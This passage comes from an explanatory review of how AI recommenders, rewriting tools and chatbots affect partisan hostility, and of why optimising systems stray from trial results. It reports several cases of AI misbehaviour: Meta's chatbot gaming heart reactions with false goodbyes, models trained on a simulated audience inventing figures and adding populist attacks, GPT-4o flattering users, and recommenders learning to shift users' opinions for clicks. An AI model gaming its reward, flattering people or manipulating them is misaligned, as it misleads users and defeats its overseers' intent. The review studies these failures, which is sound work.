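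Model forecasts can help to choose which treatments to test. o3-mini was wrong about milder words, but it correctly predicted that reframing would have a larger effect than milder words on all four measures. That is only one correct ranking of two treatments, so a company with 40 possible rewrites should not choose the best one by forecast alone. It could reasonably use the model to pick ten, add a few of the others at random to check whether the model is discarding good ones, and test them all on people. Simulated conversations can also help at this stage, by exposing instructions that make a bot rude, repetitive or factually wrong.

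Neither tone nor a model's forecast can show that a system reduces affective polarization. Researchers have to randomly assign real people to the system or a control group to show that, and then ask them how they feel about the other party.

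## Systems steered by an instruction or by audience response: four studies and a theory

Most of the AI systems in the experiments so far were fixed treatments. A company can instead give a system a goal, such as matching users' interests or earning likes, and let it select content that serves that goal. The goal can be a sentence in a prompt, which steers a finished model, or a reward in training, which changes the model itself. Four recent studies cover both methods, but none measured how people feel about the other party. They therefore show what content such systems present to people, but not how people respond to it.

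### Reranking YouTube with two different instructions

An instruction is the weaker way to steer a model. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used one to reorder the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one on screen. They used the browsing records of American adults between October 2021 and December 2022. The records did not include YouTube's suggestions, so an earlier project had replayed each person's viewing with an automated account and saved the top 30 suggestions after every video. The researchers built 9,848 sessions from 97 people, and each session contained ten watched videos and the suggestions that followed. The sessions overlap heavily, so they contain much less independent information than 9,848 separate sessions would.

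Three language models, none trained for this task, ranked the suggestions: GPT-4o-mini, the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, an open model. Each received short summaries of the watched videos and the candidates. The personalising instruction was to rank the videos by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. The constrained instruction added that the models should include different legitimate viewpoints where possible and not promote conspiratorial, extremist or misleading content.

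The main results cover the 5,965 sessions with a right-leaning history, because too few sessions had a left-leaning history for stable estimates. GPT-4o-mini labelled each video as conspiratorial, extremist or neither. The table gives the probability that a flagged video ranked above an unflagged one. A score of 0.50 means the ranking was unrelated to the label, and YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

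| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalising | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Constrained | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

With the personalising instruction, two of the three models moved flagged videos up the list. Such videos made up about 35% of the top five suggestions, weighted by position, compared with 20% in YouTube's order. The instruction did not mention conspiracies, but some people had watched conspiratorial videos, and the models matched their viewing histories. A simpler method that ranked videos only by how similar their text was to the history scored 0.68, so the problem comes from matching what people have already watched and is not unique to language models.

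With all three models, the personalising instruction also narrowed the range of political views in the top ten suggestions. The constrained instruction restored that range to about the level of YouTube's list, but not detectably above it, even though it asked for diverse viewpoints. It did reduce flagged videos to below YouTube's level with every model. It lost most of the personalising instruction's improvement in matching people's interests, although its rankings still matched their usual topics slightly better than YouTube's order did.

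GPT-5.6 Sol did not promote flagged videos even without the constraints. In a separate test that asked the models to rank videos by partisan match, it declined 590 of 600 requests, so its developer's built-in restrictions may also have affected its ordinary rankings. Ghasemian and colleagues could not check this. A company that switched from Sol to Qwen3.8 and kept the same prompt might start promoting conspiracy videos.

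The effect of the personalising instruction also depended on the subject. Using artificial viewing histories, the researchers made the models choose between videos on the same topic from the opposing side and videos on other topics from the viewer's own side. On abortion and immigration, the models favoured the same topic, so they ranked opposing views highest. On elections, which overlap with many other subjects, they tended to favour the viewer's side. With the same prompt, a model could therefore show a viewer opponents' arguments about abortion but allies' arguments about elections.

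The labels behind the table are imperfect. In a sample of 300 videos that people also judged, 38% of the videos the classifier flagged were not conspiratorial or extremist according to the human judges, and the classifier missed 12% of those that were. The two human judges agreed only moderately before a third settled their disagreements. The classifier's definition of extremism includes "extreme polarization", so some false alarms may be ordinary but strongly partisan videos. If so, part of the apparent rise in problematic content is the rise in like-minded content counted again. GPT-4o-mini labelled the videos, and the constraints had their smallest effect when it also ranked them, so there is less reason to worry that the constraints only looked effective because one model did both.

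The results cannot be converted into feeling-thermometer points, because Piccardi and colleagues changed warmth toward the other party by reducing hostile political posts, and a video about a secret government plot doesn't have to attack the other party.

### Small slants in rewritten posts

A model can also push content in a direction nobody asked for. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write posts from people's arguments or improve posts people had written, on 13 contested topics including gun control, feminism and the death penalty. The researchers told the models to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a similar tool for improving posts.

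Classifiers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite. Google's Gemma 3 made a set of tweets more favourable on every topic except atheism, and the other models mostly shifted texts in the same direction. The opinions that models gave when prompted correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they slanted other people's posts. On atheism, the models gave positive opinions but tended to make people's posts more negative. A company that checks only the opinions a model gives when prompted could miss such a slant.

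To see how slants might spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. At each step, a person combines their original opinion with what they read from the people they follow:

new opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average of the rewritten posts they read

Here *s* is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post part of the way toward a fixed point *n*:

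rewritten post = *m* × writer's opinion + (1 − *m*) × *n*

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the population's average opinion eventually moves by:

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, *n* is 0.70 and *m* is 0.8. A single round of rewriting moves the average post by 0.06. The long-run shift is about 0.10 (1.6 times as much) with a stubbornness of 0.3, and about 0.19 (3.2 times as much) with a stubbornness of 0.1. The shift grows because readers move toward the rewritten posts and then write new posts from their changed opinions, which the AI rewrites in turn.

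Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using slants they estimated from Gemma's rewrites of real texts. When 60% of users had their posts rewritten, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

That figure depends on how easily people change their minds, and the study had no human participants. In the formula, the network amplifies a slant only if stubbornness is below 0.5. Levy's null result for political opinions suggests that many people are quite stubborn, at least about familiar issues. The slants are well supported, but the 8.9 comes from a model of society and should not be used as a forecast.

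Rewriting can also make disagreement look smaller. In the example above, posts at 0.20 and 0.80 move to 0.30 and 0.78, so the two sides appear closer, mainly because one of them has moved. An evaluator who measured only the distance between them would record an improvement. The midpoint in Walter's experiments has the same problem.

Sometimes a slant comes from the platform's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. Using X's published prompt, they gave Grok 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. Another language model then classified the 1,170 claims Grok produced. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims backed the writer and 10% opposed the writer, compared with more than half and 4% for posts opposing abortion.

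The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. Neither form of bias was statistically significant without the guideline telling Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", which does not mention abortion. All the posts were from 2016 and about a single issue, so the audit does not establish a general conservative slant, but it shows that a vague instruction about style can lead a system to favour one side of a debate.

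### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Training on users' reactions is a stronger form of steering, because it changes what a model tends to write. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can respond to a message with a heart, or "love" reaction. About 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers, who worked at Meta, chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

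The training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected a million examples of replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a small model to predict the chance that a reply would get one.
2. A larger model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and scoring models selected the best. Separate scores covered helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.
3. The researchers trained the larger model on the selected replies and repeated the process, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

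They gave predicted hearts a weight of 0 in a baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
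| Baseline | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The word "bye" spread because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing it were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive version began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, it answered several unintelligible messages in a row by wishing the user well and saying goodbye. Both trained versions ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline did.

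The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million replies (1,280 instead of 1,000). Replies containing "bye" increased by about 20,800 per million. If each of those extra replies had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would explain only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from less conspicuous changes. The replies had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Removing the goodbyes would therefore have fixed the most embarrassing problem but probably left most of the change in place.

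Han and colleagues report visible exploitation of the reward only in the aggressive version, because the moderate version did not say goodbye repeatedly. But the moderate version already showed more than half of the aggressive version's increase in the use of "bye". A reviewer who read a few dozen of its conversations would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

The model that predicted hearts had looked very reliable before this training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts. In the new test, it correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but its scores were a poor guide to whether the replies were good. It had difficulty telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward a refusal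 with a heart.

Of the four studies, this one provides the best evidence of what training for audience response does in practice, since it involved a real product and real users. But it did not concern politics, and Han and colleagues measured reactions, not opinions. A political chatbot trained in the same way might become warmer and more polite, which could help relations between the parties. It might also learn to agree with its users, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment were most satisfied with a bot that shared both their party and their opinion.

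### Training models to win a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, directly on persuasive tasks. The models wrote campaign speeches for real candidates, sales pitches for products and social media posts about news articles. For the posts, El and Zou told the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts", and the other tasks had similar conditions.

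For each article, the model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who each commented on the posts and liked one. El and Zou trained the model on the post that most characters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. They tested the trained models against the untrained ones on 1,024 new articles, and used GPT-4o to check each post for figures not in the source.

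| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Posts with added figures before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, choices only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The study's best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from the second row. The 7.5% is the amount by which the trained model's share of wins exceeded an even split, not a predicted increase in likes per post. The 188.6% is an increase from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48, which is serious for a news service, although 95% of the posts still passed the check. In Llama, the same training made added figures less common.

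"Disinformation" here means any number that is not in the source. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. This could be careless rounding, so the check could overstate how misleading the posts had become. It could also understate the problem, because it ignores false claims without numbers.

The campaign speeches are more relevant to affective polarization. El and Zou counted speeches with charged populist language, such as "take back" or "fight for the people". After training, the share rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. In one case, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions described an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". For anyone worried about hostility between the parties,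 this is more troubling than a wrong casualty figure, because the speech now attacks opponents and a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with it.

For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain was Llama's, while Qwen, which produced both increases, gained only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

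The simulated audience is the study's main weakness. Its characters came from a collection of profiles that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They saw the two posts but not the article, so they could not tell if a number was invented. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. A model can also wrongly predict how people will react to wording, as Feroz and Kunst found with their headlines.

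El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again in every case, by 14% to 25% in relative terms. Added figures in social media posts rose in only one of four cases, and in three of eight across both audiences. The finding about populist language is therefore more robust than the one about disinformation, although the increase in disinformation has been given more prominence.

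Real people took part in only one test, which compared sales pitches written by Llama. The 38 participants made 925 comparisons and preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of them, close to the 55.9% that the simulation had predicted. This supports the claim that a model can learn from a simulated audience how to appeal to a real one. It does not show that voters prefer the more populist speeches or that readers like posts with invented figures.

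Developers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its subject, but it accepted the jobs for sales and social media.

### User tampering: a recommender that plans ahead

The systems described so far got their scores from people as they already were, but a recommender that plans ahead could also raise its score by changing people. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They released an earlier version of the paper in 2021.

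It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. For a recommender, each action is a suggestion and the reward is usually a click or a like. The system also has a record of how the user responded to earlier suggestions. Because it counts future rewards as well as the next one, it can learn to make a suggestion that brings little reward now if that leads to more later.

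Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show that a click record is not enough to describe a user. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. A causal diagram therefore needs another variable for the user's opinions and interests, which the recommender cannot observe.

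With that item included, a suggestion can lead to a reward by two routes:

- suggestion → click record → reward
- suggestion → user's opinions → later click record → later reward

The designers want the first route, in which the system earns clicks by suggesting things the user likes. The second route is to change the user's opinions. If suggestions can do this, and some opinions produce more clicks than others, the system can earn more reward by changing opinions, even if no one intended or programmed it to.

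The diagram shows only that tampering is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different suggestion from the one it would have learned to make if suggestions had no effect on opinions. The definition applies whichever way opinions move, so a recommender that drew people toward the centre because centrists were easier to please would also be tampering.

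To see whether a system would learn this, they simulated a recommender that made 30 suggestions in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five kinds of user differed in how likely they were to click on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Under the simulation's one rule about opinion change, left-wing and right-wing users became more likely to click on articles from their own side whenever they received one from the opposing side.

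The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not use the strategy on centrists because the rule did not apply to them. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

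A hypothetical example shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose the strong left user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, and each right-wing article shown multiplies the chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1. Showing one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately but adds 0.04 for every later left-wing article, so the recommender gains clicks overall if at least eight left-wing articles follow. A system that considered only the next click would never show the right-wing article.

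The simulation cannot show how likely any of this is on a real platform, because its designers wrote the rule that made tampering advantageous. They based the rule on the backfire that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans, but backfire seems to be uncommon, and that finding concerned policy views, not clicks. The theory does not depend on backfire, however. Any lasting influence of suggestions on what people later click would open the second route. A more ordinary example is showing people so much of one subject that they come to care about it.

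A crude strategy earned similar rewards without tampering. It made random suggestions for the first third of the session, then repeated whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system still arrived at the polarizing strategy each time they retrained it. The similar rewards can also be read more hopefully, since they imply that a platform could forbid such strategies with little loss of reward, at least in a setting this simple.

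### What evidence from real platforms adds

Evidence from real platforms supports parts of the theory, most strongly the claim that suggestions influence users. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the recommender caused a lasting change in whom people followed, which shows that a recommender can change what people choose to see later. The experiment does not show that the algorithm selected posts because they would have this effect.

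Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, had begun using reinforcement learning in their recommendation systems. Whether such a system tampers with its users also depends on how far ahead it plans and what it has learned. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) extended the idea by simulating recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but stated that the work was not meant to prove that tampering was already happening.

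Ghasemian and colleagues describe two audits of YouTube. One found no path toward extremist videos and only very mild ideological narrowing. In the other, the recommender steered users with extreme tastes toward more moderate content. These results count against the idea that YouTube radicalises its users to keep them watching. They don't settle whether it tampers with users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, because that would require comparing what the recommender learned with what it would have learned if its suggestions could not change anyone.

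Meta's chatbot is evidence of a different problem. It learned an easy way to earn hearts from people without changing what they wanted. Its goodbyes probably discouraged them from continuing the conversation, which a system that planned for long-term use would avoid. Han and colleagues list retention (whether users come back) among the signals to explore next, but warn that it is much harder to predict from individual replies. A chatbot trained on retention could earn more reward by changing what its users want, which is the second route in the diagram.

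## Why an effect measured for a fixed treatment does not predict an optimising system

When a company trains a system to score well on an objective, the closest evidence about its effect on users is often a trial of a fixed treatment. The trial predicts that effect well as long as the system does roughly what the experimenters did. But training favours whatever behaviour scores best, and that may be behaviour no participant in the trial saw.

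### The argument in formal terms

An experiment on a treatment *t* compares people who receive it with people who don't, and estimates the average difference in some outcome. A deployed system has no single treatment. It follows a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Let *x* be a situation (the user and the history so far), *a* an action such as posting a particular reply, and *d*(*x*, *a*) the average change that the action causes in that situation. Then:

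effect of the system = average over *x* of [sum over *a* of π(*a* | *x*) × *d*(*x*, *a*)]

Here π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *x*. The experiment estimates only the average of *d*(*x*, *t*). The two quantities match if the system always does *t* with similar people, or if its other actions happen to work equally well on average.

Researchers can make more predictions from a trial that assigns several actions at random, because they can reweight its results. If the system will use a reply twice as often as the trial did, they count that reply's results double. This requires what Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call full support in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, which means that in every situation, the trial had some chance of taking each action the system might take there. Otherwise, the estimate is off by the expected effect of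 the untried actions.

A larger trial does not remove this error. In one of Sachdeva and colleagues' examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a learner with unlimited data may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, because reweighting effectively gives untried actions a reward of zero, the best possible on that scale. A company's own records have the same limitation, since they contain no information about the rewards of actions that the earlier system never chose (*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, 2022).

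A system that writes text cannot have full support, because it can produce a practically endless number of replies. A company therefore has to assume that similar replies have similar effects. This assumption is often reasonable, but Feroz and Kunst found that softening a headline's wording had no effect, while reframing the same headline helped.

*External Validity* (2015) quotes the economist Charles Manski's definition, under which an experiment has external validity if the treated group's outcomes are distributed as they would be in an actual programme. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats the use of a proxy for the real treatment or the real outcome as a separate problem. An optimising system makes both problems worse at once, because training changes the treatment in whatever way improves the score on the outcome measure.

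### An invented example

Suppose a system can take three actions, with the following average effects in thermometer points. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Thermometer gap | Warmth toward out-party | Warmth toward own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | +4 | −1 |
| B | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| C | −8 | 0 | −8 |

A and B might be two kinds of friendly message from the other side. C might be a stream of stories about scandals in the user's own party.

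In a hypothetical study, researchers give treatment A to half of their treated participants and treatment B to the other half. They report that the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 4 points, and that people felt 3 points warmer toward the other party. A company reads this and trains a system to make the gap as small as possible. The system settles on a different treatment, C. The gap shrinks by 8 points, twice what the study found, and the company may think its product has done better than expected. But users like the other party no more than before, so the gap shrank because they like their own party less.

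If A and B had been the only options, the system would have chosen A, and the trial's results for the people who received A would have correctly predicted the system's effects.

Now suppose the system uses A half the time and C half the time. Reweighting the trial's data predicts the gap will shrink by 2.5 points, but it shrinks by 6.5 because C contributes the other 4. The prediction for warmth toward the other party, +2, happens to be right because C has no effect on warmth, but nobody could have known that from the trial.

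A system rewarded for warmth toward the other party would have chosen A, so a better objective solves this example. Rewarding warmth would not help, however, if a fourth action raised it by misinforming people about their opponents, as Kim and colleagues' agreeing out-party chatbot could.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

In the trial of A and B, a smaller gap went together with more warmth toward the other party, and C broke that connection. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, and research on feeds and chatbots offers a likely example of each:

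- Regressional: a score combines the goal with noise, so the top scorer is partly lucky, as the best-looking of the five Prosocial Ranking Challenge rankers probably was.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. The Challenge's discarded nuance score would have done so if a system had written posts to maximise it.
- Causal: the score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal. The goodbyes of Meta's chatbot are an example.
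- Adversarial: other people learn how the score works and exploit it, as a writer might by adding a compassionate phrase to an attack.

The harm from optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the problem stays weak. If very large errors are common enough, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same two cases as one where further optimisation becomes useless and one where it becomes harmful.

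Action C is a large error of this kind. If it were one of 1,000 possible actions, a trial that assigned actions at random to 2,000 people would show it to about two of them, so it would barely affect the average. But a system that searches for the smallest gap would use it constantly. A test before launch can therefore give a reassuring result and still miss the action the system will use most.

Researchers have measured this decline in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the gold model's preferences, then optimised a system for the second model's score. As the system moved further from its starting point, its score from the gold model rose and then fell. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, often found the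 same pattern across a wide range of simulated environments.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much more optimisation a company can afford if it collects more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 of its comparisons between replies. The gain in gold score followed a simple rule:

gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

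*M* is the number of comparisons, and *K* limits how far training may move the system from its starting point. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and may make the system worse. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. None of this work used political outcomes, so it does not show when further optimisation would stop helping a system meant to reduce hostility between parties.

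### Better scores without better relations

No published experiment has trained a deployed system to minimise the thermometer gap and then surveyed its users. Every account of how such a system would go wrong is therefore partly inference, though evidence supports many of the steps.

Some fixed treatments, such as Stray and colleagues' rankers and Kim and colleagues' dissenting own-party chatbot, already seem to make people feel less warmly toward their own party. This suggests that a system rewarded for narrowing the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party would learn to do more of it. That seems likely if it is easier to make people think less of their own politicians than to make them like their opponents, but nobody has compared how hard the two are.

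A system scored on how little hostile political content it shows could do well by hiding all political posts. In the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, this would remove about two other political posts for every hostile one. Users would probably know less about the news, as people did when researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. A company could report a perfect hostility score even if users' feelings toward the opposing party had not improved.

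The Diverse Approval ranker could not do this, because its designers required at least 15% of each batch, and briefly 20%, to be posts about political or social issues. They set this floor to guarantee a minimum dose of the treatment. Without such a floor, nothing would make an optimising system keep any political posts.

Even a system that removed only hostile posts might remove the wrong ones. An exploratory analysis in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* linked particular categories, including posts expressing partisan animosity, to colder feelings toward the other party. If a system's score counts all categories equally, it may remove whichever are easiest to remove rather than those linked to colder feelings.

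The average can also improve because hostile people leave. Suppose a platform has 100 users, of whom 20 have a thermometer gap of 80 points and 80 have a gap of 35. The average is 44. If half of the more hostile group quits, the average falls to 40, although nobody's feelings have changed. This did not seem to happen in Stray and colleagues' experiment, but none of their rankers was rewarded for driving hostile users away, as a system scored on the average of its current users would be.

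### Rewarding what users like

A system might instead be trained on user satisfaction. The experiments with added news and out-party chatbots found that some treatments that reduce hostility are unpleasant, which suggests that such a system would drop them.

Training on approval went wrong in a similar way when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and "fueling anger". The company began withdrawing it three days later. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to too much training on short-term feedback, particularly users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of other reward signals. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off,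 but OpenAI launched it because A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, gave favourable results.

OpenAI had tested the updated model itself on real users, which avoids the problem of untried actions. The results were still misleading because the tests measured whether people liked the model. Nobody measured whether the update made users angrier at the other party.

### Writers who adapt to the ranker

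A new ranking rule can also change what people write. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a ranker that never changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked documents in six domains, including news and debate. After each round, a statistical model identified the five features that best distinguished the top tenth of documents. Another language model then rewrote about 29% of the rest to resemble the top tenth. A model from a third family judged quality.

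At the start, documents closer to the winning profile tended to be better. After 20 rounds, this correlation had weakened in all six domains, by an average of 0.07. When the researchers made documents imitate randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all in the three domains they tested, so rewriting alone does not explain the change. Quality did not generally fall, so the simulation supports only the conclusion that a high rank became a poorer sign of quality. It is a fairly safe inference that politicians and commentators would also adapt their writing to a compassion score if it brought them readers.

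Ordinary trials are badly suited to detecting how writers respond to a new algorithm. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) explains that writers take longer to respond than readers do. A platform also cannot easily put writers into separate treatment groups, because it would have to show their work to only some of its users.

### Shared errors and later versions

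A thousand human moderators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose each moderator's influence on users' warmth toward one party is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average error across all 1,000 will typically be about 0.16 points. If a single model with an error drawn from the same distribution replaces them, the average error will typically be about 5 points, because every user gets the same one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit them all. Using several models might not cancel the error either, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that different models mostly slanted rewritten posts in the same direction. No one has yet measured how any such error affects relations between parties.

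A trial with 10,000 participants and one model samples only one system, so its confidence interval does not cover differences between models. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they run an experiment in a few countries and want to predict the result in another. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, point out that such experiments often have fewer sites than there are site features that could alter the effect. They calculate a range of possible effects under stated assumptions instead of a single forecast.

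The model may also change after the trial. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and others that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

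In medical research, evidence about AI models can be well out of date by the time it is published. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. The delay came mostly from choosing older models, since 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family. Only half of the trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration. No study has shown that an update reversed a system's effect on affective polarization, but updates can change a system's behaviour so much that it is unsafe to assume the effect stayed the same.

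### How far the replies succeed

Human campaigners and existing platforms also optimise. Campaigns keep the messages that raise money, and the control groups in most feed experiments used rankers that the platforms had tuned for engagement. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore with these practices, not with a world free of manipulation. A new system could be an improvement even if it exploits its objective a little, because the feed it replaces may do so more. Forecasts from fixed treatments are still unreliable for AI systems, and the same reasoning implies that they are unreliable for human campaigns, which differ from AI systems mainly in trying fewer messages and tailoring them less closely to each person.

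The reply that a frozen classifier behaves like a fixed treatment is largely correct. If a company deploys the same model with the same ranking rule that researchers tested, users will experience much the same treatment, at least for the first few months. Over time, the treatment may change because writers can adapt to a frozen ranker, as they did in Gao and colleagues' simulation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses economic theory to explain another advantage of the design. If a model learns only to predict and people apply their preferences afterwards, they can change those preferences without having lost information in training. This works less well when the people applying the rule find it hard to use.

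Constraints and weak optimisation can limit the damage considerably. In the invented example, a rule that warmth toward one's own party may not fall by more than 2 points would exclude C and leave A as the best choice. A company can also limit how often the system does anything new. Suppose the system must use the trial's mix of A and B 90% of the time and may do anything in the remaining 10%. If it uses C for that 10%, warmth toward the other party rises by 2.7 points instead of the forecast 3. If the company can assume that no action changes this warmth by more than 10 points either way, it knows before launch that the increase will be between 1.7 and 3.7 points.

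Sachdeva and colleagues tested a related idea and found it particularly effective to consider only policies that seldom take untried actions. Developers of language models commonly use a softer version. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual training objective:

objective = expected reward − τ × distance from the reference model

A larger τ keeps the trained model closer to the original. A theoretical result supports holding back even with very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to produce catastrophe. Limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results instead.

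It is hard to choose what to constrain and how strongly. A penalty on distance limits how much a model's wording changes, but a small change in wording may have a large effect on readers. Gao and colleagues cite work by Kwa and others showing that such penalties do not always prevent severe failures, and Meta's chatbot learned its goodbyes despite one. Constraints are still the most useful of the replies in practice, but a company that uses them also has to measure the outcomes it cares about after training.

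A platform does not always have to lose engagement to reduce hostility. Time on X rose under rankers that reduced polarization, and likes, shares and other actions there rose by about 0.4 a day in Stray and colleagues' pooled estimate, though total actions across all three platforms did not change detectably. These results do not show that a system trained for engagement would reduce hostility, because people chose these rankers for their expected social benefits.

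Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may still be able to make some social improvements without losing business. If so, a company can improve both social outcomes and business for a while. But training a system only for engagement would not favour the changes that also reduce hostility over those that don't. Once the changes that improve both ran out, the company would have to decide how much engagement to give up.

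## Designing an evaluation of an AI intervener: a worked example

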